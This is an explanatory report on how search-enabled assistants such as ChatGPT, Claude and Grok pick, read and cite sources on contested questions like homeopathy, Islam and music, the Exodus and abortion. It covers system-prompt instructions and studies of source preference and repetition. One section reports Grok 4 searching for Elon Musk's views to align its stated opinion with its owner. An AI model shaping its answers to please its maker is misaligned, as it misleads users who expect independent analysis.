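# How search-enabled AI assistants judge sources on contested religious and ideological questions

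## Background: what an assistant decides when it searches

A search-enabled assistant is a language model that searches the web, reads some of the results and writes an answer with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all work this way when search is on, and Google places a similar answer, the AI Overview, above many of its search results. The choice of pages hardly matters for most questions, because any reliable page gives the same boiling point or election date, but it can determine the answer on religion, politics and pseudoscience, where the parties disagree about who counts as an authority.

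A search engine also makes choices when it ranks its results, but the reader sees the ranking and can pick from it. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe the change as one from choosing among sources to reading a single answer in one voice. Someone who looks up the Exodus in a list of links sees a synagogue's site, a museum and a sceptic's blog side by side, and can at least notice that they disagree. In a composed answer the disagreement survives only if the model puts it in. Few readers go behind the answer to check. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, against 15% where no summary appeared. (Longer searches and questions bring up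 summaries more often, so the summary may not account for the whole gap.)

The composed answer also draws on fewer sources and sounds more certain. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 real search queries and found that GPT-4o-mini with search cited a median of three sources, while Google's first page offers nine or ten. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up a 40% smaller share of its text than when the same model answered without search. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,004 participants mock result pages on four debated health topics. Their attitudes shifted about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the summary's stance, a modest effect from a single mock page. Support for policies shifted detectably only when the summary stressed harms.

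### Provenance, closeness and credibility

*PROV-DM*, a model for recording provenance from the web-standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the people, activities and things involved in producing a piece of data. The provenance of a claim in an assistant's answer is where the claim originated and who relayed it before it reached the cited page.

A primary source is an original record or first-hand testimony bearing on a question. A secondary source reports, interprets or combines primary ones. The same text can be either, depending on the question. A political party's website, for example, is a primary source for what the party promises but weak evidence of whether its promises would work.

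Source credibility is how far a reader can expect a source to be accurate, judging by its record, expertise and methods. It can easily differ from closeness to the primary evidence. A good encyclopaedia's entry on homeopathy, for example, summarises a review that pools trials, which record patients. The entry is three steps from the patients but is still a credible guide. A homeopath's casebook records patients at first hand, but it has no comparison group, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the remedy from the ordinary course of a cold. The closeness rule gives a source more weight the fewer steps separate it from the primary evidence, so it would rank the casebook above the encyclopaedia.

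A citation is the link that an assistant attaches to a statement, and its presence proves little about whether the linked page supports that statement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence through AI systems, distinguishes whether a citation is present, whether the cited page is relevant, and whether the page supports or contradicts the claim. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking answers about scholarly papers, treats attribution as matching each statement to cited passages, so an answer can fail by leaving statements uncited or by citing passages that do not sufficiently support them.

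### Four kinds of contested question

Whether homeopathy works better than placebo is an empirical question, and the settled answer is no. A good source is a systematic review of controlled trials, or a health authority's assessment based on one. A single favourable trial is a poor source, even if it was run honestly, because among many trials of an inert remedy a few will come out positive by chance. A homeopathic society is a good source on what homeopaths believe, but its claims are weak evidence that homeopathy works.

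"What does Islam teach about music?" is a question of doctrine that no experiment can settle, so an accurate answer correctly reports who teaches what. Muslim jurists disagree. Some forbid most instruments, while others allow music under conditions, and both groups cite the Qur'an and hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds. A good source names the scholar or legal school that holds a view and the text that view relies on. A fatwa, a jurist's legal opinion, is excellent evidence of that jurist's position, but a historian of Islamic law is usually a better source on the range of opinion across the tradition.

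"Did the Exodus happen?" is a question about the past, and the main text that reports the event is sacred to the people who most want to know. Good sources are archaeologists, Egyptologists and scholars who date and compare the biblical texts. They have found no Egyptian record or desert remains of a departure on the scale the Book of Exodus describes, though many allow that a smaller event may lie behind the story. The question is hard for an assistant because a believer who takes the book as reliable testimony will reject that choice of experts. If the user instead asks "What does Judaism teach about the Exodus?", the question is about doctrine, and the main sources are the book and its rabbinic commentators.

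"Should abortion be legal?" is a policy and value dispute that evidence alone cannot answer. A good source for a position is a capable defender of it in their own words, so an answer needs several sources. A neutrality rule, which instructs the assistant not to favour one side, suits this question far better than it suits homeopathy. But value disputes also involve empirical claims, which need the same sources as any other empirical claim. Aral and colleagues relay a case in which Google's AI summary included the claim that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study behind the claim had found the raised risk in women who opted out of an abortion. Opening the study would have caught that error, but balancing the two camps would not.

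### From prompt to citation

When a user asks the question about Islam and music, an assistant with search available first decides whether to search at all. OpenAI's developer guide says the model makes this choice by default. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent guide for Claude, says Claude searches for information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly from "stable knowledge" such as established facts. A centuries-old legal debate looks a lot like stable knowledge. If the model treats it that way, it consults no outside sources, and its answer reflects the balance of opinion in its training text, with no links for the user to check.

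Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Written instructions explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140. It is less clear that searching more improves answers. Scores for factual accuracy rose with search for three of the models but fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3.41 to 3.29 out of 5. That drop is weak evidence, because a language model did the scoring, and in a small human check its scores were within one point of the annotators' only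 two-thirds of the time.

If the model does search, it rewrites the prompt into queries. Amani and colleagues also collected chat logs that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated. Most prompts there ran to more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The sources the model finds depend heavily on which words it keeps. "Is music haram" (forbidden) will probably bring up sites that exist to issue rulings, and "history of music in Islam" will bring up historians. The model won't see a page that matches neither phrase, however good the page is. Later queries in the logs grew narrower, with added names, dates and places, and some of the new terms came from pages that earlier queries had returned. So a source found early can lead the model to others like it.

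The search engine then returns its results, and the quantities vary by product:

| Product (user logs) | Queries per prompt | Pages returned per prompt | Share of returned pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

The sites also vary by assistant. Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's search results but were not among the top domains in Claude's. Religion queries seem to bring up more sites where anyone can post. In Huang and colleagues' sample, Google's AI Overviews cited the question-and-answer site Quora for 21% of religion queries, compared with 8% of queries across all topics.

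Developers who build products on these models can also control which sites they search. OpenAI lets them list up to 100 domains to allow or block, and its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows medical sites such as PubMed and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That list is sensible for a drug, but it is much harder to imagine one for Islam and music that every school of Islamic law would accept. With newer versions of Claude's search tool, the model can also write code that filters the results before it reads them. Anthropic offers this as a way to save processing, but a crude test of relevance can discard a page before the model has read it.

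Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, offer some evidence from politics on how much of the selection happens this early. In May 2026 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with search on, where American and Japanese parties stood on various issues, and counted a party's own website as the primary source. These sites made up 67.2% of GPT-5's citations on American parties and 16.5% of Claude's. For Claude and Gemini, party sites were already scarce in the search results, which suggests that the queries and the search engine mattered more than any preference at the moment of citing. The inference is indirect, because the companies do not disclose which engines they use and the researchers had to substitute Brave's.

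Next the model decides which results to open. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which the model can search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch the full text of a page; or stop and answer. The model can miss a source at any of these steps. It may rely on the snippet and never open the page, or open it and overlook the relevant passage. It may also stop too soon, as GPT-5-mini did on 75 of 100 tasks in one of the paper's tests. Defences against automated reading can also make pages unavailable, and they blocked about one step in twelve when another model, MiroThinker-30B, attempted a set of hard browsing tasks. These models are small by current standards and the tasks involved finding obscure facts, so the rates will not carry over to a question about music,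 though blocking will probably still occur. If a journal of Islamic law blocks automated readers but a forum post paraphrasing its article is accessible, the model can read only the forum post.

When drafting its answer, the model combines what it read with what it learned in training. Yu and colleagues also examined long research reports by two AI systems and found that in 10 of 100 reports by one and 23 of 100 by the other, the system overlooked a conflict between sources or relied too heavily on those it encountered first or most prominently. On the music question, an assistant could confidently state that "Islam forbids music" because a strict site happened to rank at the top of the search results.

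An assistant chooses its citations last, and they are a poor record of the earlier steps. OpenAI says a model often consults more pages than it cites, and developers can request the full list. In the donated logs, the share of returned pages that were cited ranged from 1.8% on Grok to 34.1% on DeepSeek. Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% when the researchers queried it through the developer interface, though with different prompts. This is a reason for caution about any audit that tests the interface and draws conclusions about the app. Popular sites were more likely to be cited. Amani and colleagues call the cited domains more "authoritative", but they measured this with the Tranco list, which ranks websites by popularity, not accuracy.

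They also checked where the claims in the answers came from. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least another 15% or so matched no returned page and presumably came from training. A user who asks about music may therefore read a sentence that the model took from a fatwa site, while the nearest link goes to Wikipedia.

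## How instructions, queries and search results set the range of sources

### Instructions about sources

Before a user types anything, an assistant receives a long text from its developer called the system prompt. Most users never see this text, which sets out the assistant's name, tone and tools. It can also influence which sources the assistant chooses, and xAI, the maker of Grok, has used it that way several times.

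In the bluntest case, in February 2025, users of the social network X noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin of xAI, the Musk-owned company that makes Grok, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that the company removed it once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). A model that followed the instruction would have excluded pages because of their conclusions, however good their evidence.

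Later instructions were less crude. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one from about May 2025 that warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In July xAI went further with the prompt for the newly released Grok 4, which told the model to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". The model would repeat these lines on request, and the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) published them in *Grok*. A slightly older wording that Willison also quotes applied the same approach to current events and statistics. On 11 July xAI told the version of Grok that replies to people on X to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder's *New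 York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

A model told to represent all parties must first decide who they are. For the question about Islam and music, they could be the jurists who forbid instruments and those who allow them, or Muslims and critics of Islam. The line about media bias discounts pages by type of publisher. It covers only "subjective viewpoints", so a newspaper's vote count should keep its full weight, but the model has to separate fact from opinion in every article it reads. The 11 July line resembles the closeness rule because it lowers trust in secondary sources as such. It names only the mainstream media, but an encyclopaedia and a systematic review of homeopathy trials are also secondary sources.

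The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using xAI's prompts from different dates. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that prompts shift answers, but weaker evidence about sources, because the newspaper scored what Grok said rather than what it read, and because xAI had also told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The evidence on sources is mainly anecdotal. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, describes a reply in which Grok reportedly cited the conservative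 Heritage Foundation when it called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

Outsiders also cannot be sure that they have the whole prompt. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on 8 July 2025, xAI blamed several instructions, including one to tell it like it is. Willison could not find that instruction in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company, now called SpaceXAI, keeps a public collection of Grok prompts on GitHub. As of September 2026, the collection had last been updated on 18 November 2025, so it contained nothing written for Grok-4.3, which came out in May 2026.

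### Grok 4 and the search for Elon Musk's views

Grok 4 also consulted a source that no known instruction named. On 11 July 2025 Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and told it to answer in one word. Its displayed reasoning began with statements that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial topic. Grok then searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. The displayed reasoning included a statement that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and Grok answered "Israel".

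When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". But two other people had seen the searches for Musk on the same topic, and The Decoder reports them for questions on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, though not for a question about the best type of mango.

Willison's best guess was that Grok often searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion because the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He doubted that a hidden instruction to follow Musk was responsible, since neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions, both of which Grok printed when he asked, mentioned consulting Musk. Grok's response to a small change of wording supports his guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then wrote a long answer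 with a table of arguments for both sides, despite the demand for a single word. The table cited the BBC and Pew Research next to the pro-Israel site c4israel.org and the British paper *Socialist Worker*, which is roughly what an instruction to represent all parties would produce. These are single runs of a system whose answers vary, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Four days later xAI gave much the same account. The company said that when asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion but that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added another instruction, which required responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It was thus using the prompt to suppress a preference that, by its own account, came from the model's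 reasoning about who had made it. That preference was visible only in the search trace, not in the published prompt.

### Claude's instructions, official and leaked

Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the current and earlier system prompts of its consumer apps, but not those of Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. The Claude Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026) has no general rule to prefer original sources, but it has a narrow one for children's doses of over-the-counter medicine. When a user asks for such a dose, Claude should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government database. If Claude cannot find the label, it should not give a dose from memory.

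The closeness rule works well here because the label sets the recommended dose and everyone accepts that it does. No text has the same accepted authority on music in Islam or the legality of abortion. The official prompt's rules on even-handed treatment of political questions mostly govern what the answer contains and leave the choice of pages to the model.

The published prompts also leave out the instructions for Claude's tools, including search, so outsiders depend on leaks for those. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, counted 6,471 tokens (word fragments) about search alone in a leaked copy from May 2025. The basic rule on when to search matched Anthropic's developer guide, but the instructions also listed cases in which Claude should never search, including explanations of concepts and "history / old events". They called for 2 to 20 tool uses for research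 questions, and at least five if the query contained a phrase such as "deep dive".

If the assistant had followed those rules literally, it would have treated "Did the Exodus happen?" as a question about an old event and answered from memory. A request for a "deep dive" on the Exodus would have triggered at least five searches. So two people with the same question could have received answers with or without sources, depending on whether they used a phrase that neither knew mattered.

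The leaked text also limited Claude to one quotation of fewer than 15 words per response from the pages it found. Anthropic set this rule to respect copyright, but the exact words of a religious ruling can matter a good deal, and Claude would have had to paraphrase most of them.

Willison's extracts include no rule that ranks original sources above secondary ones, but he says he left out much of the text, so the full prompt may still contain one. Claude 4 is also several generations old. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, worked from a leaked copy of a much newer prompt and stresses how much system prompts change as the models and products do. A line in one version is therefore poor evidence of what the next version contains.

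Instructions also affect models less than their wording suggests. Amani and colleagues swapped search instructions between OpenAI models, again using prompts that outsiders had reverse-engineered. The swap cut o4-mini's searches by about a quarter (see the background section). The reverse swap had little effect, with GPT-5.3-chat searching for 140 of the 1,000 prompts under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's. GPT-4.1-mini searched for 417 under its own instructions and 407 or 440 under another model's, depending on which. Most of the difference in search rates came from the models themselves. The experiment tested only whether models search, and a rule about which sources to trust might have a stronger or weaker effect.

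### From one question to several searches

The model then writes its queries, either in a batch or one at a time. In the chat logs that users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one, read the results and then wrote the next. When the researchers used the developer interfaces instead, only GPT-5.3-chat sent queries in batches. A model that writes a batch can search for "hadith forbidding music" and "scholars who permit music" before it has read either side, but if it overlooks one side, the whole batch will miss it. A model that writes one query at a time can fill gaps as it goes, but whatever it finds first will influence the next query.

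An assistant takes search terms from the earlier conversation as well as the user's latest message. About 80% of the terms in first-round queries could be traced to the earlier conversation and about 30% to the latest message, with some terms appearing in both. Someone who has discussed remedies in a homeopath's vocabulary for ten messages may therefore get queries in that vocabulary even after asking a neutral question.

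The wording of a query affects which sources a search returns, because opposing camps often use different words for the same thing. Opponents of abortion coined the phrase "partial-birth abortion", while doctors call the procedure intact dilation and extraction. A search for the first phrase will mostly bring up campaigners, legislators and court cases, and a search for the second will mostly bring up clinical pages. Neither set of results is wrong, but a model that copies the user's phrase into its query favors one kind of source before it has compared any of them. A simple remedy is to run a second search in the other camp's terms or in the technical ones.

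The language of a query narrows the range in a similar way. Mochizuki and Noguchi asked about American parties in English and about Japanese parties in Japanese. All the sources cited for the English questions were in English, while 86% of those for the Japanese questions were in Japanese and the rest in English. Country and language changed together, so the figures do not isolate the effect of language. English pages are also a natural choice for American politics, but much less so for Islamic law. A user who asks in English whether music is permitted will mostly get scholars who write in English or have been translated, and jurists who publish only in Arabic, Urdu or Indonesian may never appear.

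### Data voids

Sometimes nearly everyone who has written about a phrase is committed to the same view. Researchers who study search engines use the term "data void" for a query on which little or no reliable material exists, so whatever does exist fills the results. Ron Wyatt, an American amateur explorer who died in 1999, said he had found Egyptian chariot wheels on the floor of the Red Sea, where Pharaoh's army is supposed to have drowned. Believers have repeated the story on many websites. Academic archaeologists have mostly ignored it, and some of the more detailed rebuttals come from other conservative Christians. An assistant that searches for "Red Sea chariot wheels" will find many pages that agree, but most of them trace back to Wyatt's own claim. The search may miss the archaeologists who could put that claim in context, because they write about the Exodus and New Kingdom Egypt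 and may not mention the wheels.

Homeopathy has many smaller voids. Reviewers of trials write about homeopathy in general, or about its use for a given illness, while homeopaths write about each remedy by name, so the more specific a question is, the more likely that only homeopaths have answered it.

Models can make this worse by narrowing their queries as they search. Narrowing usually helps with a factual question, but on a fringe claim it leads away from general works and towards pages by the people who care most about the details. An instruction to represent all parties does little to help, because the other parties have published nothing that uses the phrase being searched. The model has to search more broadly and recognise that ten pages copying one another count as one source.

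One documented data void involved Grok's surname. In the statement that explained the Musk searches, xAI said that Grok searched the internet when asked for its surname because it had none. The searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". According to Willison (2025), xAI responded by telling the model that on questions about itself "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching. This instruction avoids the problem by excluding every outside source, including accurate reporting on Grok's faults. That may be defensible for a surname, but it would be a bad general answer to data voids, because an assistant that stops searching falls back on its training text, which may contain the same pages.

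### What search engines return and models cite

Search results limit almost all of an assistant's choice of sources, so even a good source has very little chance of appearing in the answer if the search engine fails to return it. Amani and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, examined 171,264 donated conversations in which the assistants had searched the web for about 48,700 replies. About 87% of those replies came from ChatGPT, so the figures for the other three assistants rest on far fewer cases. In both the donated conversations and the controlled runs through the developer interfaces, no more than about 5% of the cited addresses came from the model's memory, and the rest came from the search results. Only 1–2% of citations led to pages that did not exist.

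The search engines return an average of 14 pages per query for ChatGPT, 9 for Claude and Grok, and between 5 and 6 for DeepSeek. Ten domains supplied 21.3% of all the results ChatGPT received in the logs and 32.3% of Grok's. In the controlled runs, the top ten supplied nearly half of what GPT-5.3-chat received. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent in DeepSeek's results but absent from those of the other three assistants. Different assistants may answer the same religious question differently partly because their search engines favour different sites.

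The models also varied widely in the share of returned pages they cited in the controlled runs, from 10.6% for GPT-5.3-chat to about 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, twice Claude's share in the user logs. A low share could mean that the model searched widely and chose strictly, or that it used many pages and credited few. Grok's answers in the logs averaged 0.7 links, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in the controlled runs averaged 8.2.

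The models' preference for popular domains was stronger still among the addresses they supplied from memory. That finding relies on Tranco, a list that merges several rankings based on measures such as visits to a site, requests for its address and links from other sites. None of this involves checking whether a site's statements are accurate. Tranco also ranks whole domains, so a historian's lecture on Islamic law and a rant about the same subject have the same rank if both are on YouTube, far above a small specialist journal.

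Popularity is related to credibility, since large news organisations and national health agencies draw many readers and also employ people to check facts. A model that favours well-known domains will therefore often choose good sources on homeopathy. It will do worse on questions where the experts work in seminaries and university departments and publish in small journals. The finding is equally consistent with models recognising good sources and with models recognising familiar names. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having people rate the cited and uncited pages for accuracy.

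### Party websites as sources on party positions

In an August 2026 study, Mochizuki and Noguchi used a more informative measure of where claims come from. They wrote 33 questions on 11 policy topics, including one about a party's current position on economic regulation and free markets. They asked three AI systems each question about five American and eight Japanese parties, using three invented user profiles, which produced 3,861 answers.

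The researchers then sorted the cited pages by publisher. Pages on the party's official domains counted as primary. For every other page, two AI systems identified the publisher from the web address and the domain's registration record, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. The resulting groups were rival parties; platforms and personal sites, where anyone can publish; news media and companies; and universities and governments.

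Party sites made up a larger share of citations in Japan (83.1% for GPT-5 and 53.7% for Claude Sonnet 4) than in the US. GPT-5 cited almost no platforms or personal sites in either country. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9% of its citations from them in the US and 17.2% in Japan. It took another 12.4% in the US and 6.1% in Japan from the sites of rival parties. A reader who asks where a party stands would probably not expect one in eight citations to come from its opponents. Invented user profiles with different ideologies and levels of political knowledge made almost no difference to the kinds of publisher cited.

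The American results varied most with the party in question:

| System | Party's own sites, Republican Party | Party's own sites, four opposition parties | Media and company sites, Republican Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% | 58.5% |

The study presents this as a difference between ruling and opposition parties, but in the US party size could explain much of the gap. There was only one ruling party, and three of the four opposition parties were the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, which newspapers write little about. The researchers consider this explanation and suggest that party sites get crowded out when many others write about a party. They then count Google hits and find that the Green Party, with more hits than either major party, does not fit. But many countries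 have a Green Party, so the count is a poor measure of how much is written about the American one. In Japan, where both groups include sizeable parties, the share of answer text that rested on party sites differed between them by no more than six percentage points.

GPT-5's 10.3% for the Republican Party may understate how close its sources were to the party, because the study did not count executive orders and official statements on government sites as primary. When a party holds the presidency, these are first-hand records of its positions and what it does in office. About a third of GPT-5's citations on the Republicans came from party sites, media and companies combined. It cited almost no platforms, so the other two-thirds must have come mainly from governments, universities and rival parties. Counting the government records as primary would raise the figures for Claude and Gemini less,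 since most of their citations on the Republicans went to media and companies.

To test whether party sites were missing from the search results or the models left them out, the researchers compared the citations with the top ten results from Brave, their stand-in for the real search engines. On American questions, the share of party sites among Claude's citations followed their share in Brave's results fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.7. For Gemini, the correlation was just under 0.6. The average gap between the two shares was 12 or 13 percentage points for both systems. These figures are the basis for the inference that the queries and the search engine mattered most.

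GPT-5 matched Brave's results less closely than Claude did. Its correlation was between 0.3 and 0.55 depending on the user profile, and its share of party sites differed from Brave's by an average of 30 to 40 points. GPT-5 may write queries that find party sites, use an engine that ranks them higher, or pick them out of a mixed list, and we can't determine which from a comparison with Brave. Claude's closer match may be because its search tool ran on Brave, as Willison wrote that he believed in his notes on the leaked Claude 4 prompt. If it still did in May 2026, the researchers were comparing Claude with results close to the ones it received, and GPT-5 with results from a different engine than its own.

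## How models weigh documents that disagree

A search on a contested question often returns pages that contradict one another, and the model has to turn them into one answer. Researchers study this step by giving a model a fixed set of documents, changing one feature of them and measuring how the answer changes. Most of these experiments use small or older models and none uses live search, so they are better evidence of what can sway a model than of how often the same features sway ChatGPT or Claude today.

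### Relevance and signs of reliability

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with real web pages. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions in 191 categories, among them religion, creationism and telepathy. They searched Google for pages on both sides and from each page kept the passage that best matched the question. They named the dataset ConflictingQA, and the version they used to test Llama-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

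The model read one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and had to answer using only those passages. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer the passage supported. If a passage in favour of homeopathy is paired with each of five opposing passages, once in each order, and the model answers "yes" in seven of the ten comparisons, the passage's win rate is 70%.

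The researchers then edited the "yes" passages, mostly with the help of another model, Claude Instant. Some edits added signs of reliability that people look for, such as scientific references, an author's contact details or a more objective tone. These made no difference or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised the win rate. Even opening the passage with "The following text is about the question:" followed by the question raised it substantially.

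The experiment doesn't show that models ignore reliability. Claude Instant wrote the references on request, so they didn't make the passages more reliable, and a model that trusted them would have been easier to fool. The passages also came without web addresses or dates, so the models had little information about who had published them. One of the successful edits added a sentence that stated the passage's answer outright, which makes a passage clearer as well as more relevant. Similarity to the question predicted win rates for four of the five models but not for GPT-4, although that result rests on only 38 passages.

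The finding about relevance is still concerning. A homeopath's page headed "Does homeopathy work for hay fever?" matches a user's question more closely than a systematic review with a technical title, so a model that gives more weight to closer matches could repeat the homeopath's conclusion.

### When the documents name their sources

Later work changed the picture mainly by telling the models where each document came from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used invented people and publishers so that what the models had learned about real ones wouldn't affect the results. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and made 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair differing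 in one detail, such as a person's date of birth.

One table might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from a social media user with a random name. The model had to choose between the two values, labelled A and B. Many models favour one position regardless of which value is there, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

They measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer. For each pair, a model's source preference is:

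P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when the researchers attribute A to the registry and B to the social media user. The source preference is +0.20 in favour of the registry. The researchers subtract the probability without sources because a model may lean towards A for other reasons. If it had given A 0.65 without sources, the same 0.70 would mean a preference of only +0.05. Averaging over all the pairs and both orders gives one figure for each match-up between two kinds of source.

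All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one marked "No source available". Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as favoring governments over newspapers, newspapers over individuals, and individuals over governments. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt.

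All the models also tended to favour popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. The newspaper preference vanished when the circulation figures were presented as article ID numbers, which suggests that large numbers alone did not cause it. The preference for popular sources fits the finding by Amani and colleagues that assistants tend to cite popular sites, but it may not explain that finding, because few web pages state how many readers they have. Academic titles had only a weak effect, which is discouraging for questions where the best source is a little-known specialist.

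The models also chose an answer when they had little basis for one. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models picked it in only a minority of cases. When no sources were named, the option's average probability ranged from 0.2% for OLMo-2 7B to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B.

### What invented sources leave out

An invented newspaper has no record of errors, political leaning or owner, whereas a model has probably read a good deal about all three for a real newspaper. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, even though he was an individual and *Pravda* an institution. Their ranking therefore cannot predict how a model would treat two real newspapers with opposite politics. Direct ratings of news outlets and audits of political citations,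 covered in later sections, are better evidence on that.

The categories fit religion even less well. A government label is informative about a date of birth because governments register births. It doesn't help a model choose between the fatwas on music from Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which permits it under conditions, and Saudi Arabia's Permanent Committee, which forbids it, because both are state bodies. But a preference for governments might rank both above an independent scholar who has spent a career on the relevant hadith, because the scholar would count only as a person.

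The experiment also used conflicts in which at most one source could be right, since Sarah Kim has only one date of birth, whereas two jurists who disagree about music can each describe their own school accurately. The researchers made the two values equally plausible, which isolates the effect of the source but leaves open whether a government label could lead a model to accept a claim it would otherwise reject, such as a health ministry's claim that homeopathy works.

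### Repetition can outweigh the source

The ranking turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how far each arrangement moved the models from their original preference:

| What supported the social media value | Average change in preference (percentage points) | Value the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
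| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

A careful reader would treat the first and third arrangements alike, since both have two witnesses, and would give no extra weight to the second, in which one person says the same thing twice. The models responded to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of witnesses. Repeating a table with no source had a similar effect. Psychologists call the human version of this the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as more accurate once they have seen it before.

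Real web pages seldom repeat each other word for word. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested looser repetition with 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. The topics ranged from world religions to vaccines and UFOs. The documents carried no source names. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade first recorded the model's answer without any documents and then added up to ten that opposed it. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The share of answers that changed was:

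| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When Llama changed its answer, it took an average of 1.27 different documents or 1.67 paraphrases. Different documents were more persuasive than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number increased.

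Some of the gap may come from how the documents were written. A version of GPT-4o produced the paraphrases, while the different documents were scraped from the web. The AI judges had rated three-quarters of that scraped text as weak evidence. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text written by language models. Naphade could have tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the different documents too. But the tables in the other experiment were exact copies, so better writing cannot account for that result. Together, the two studies are good evidence that repetition itself has an effect.

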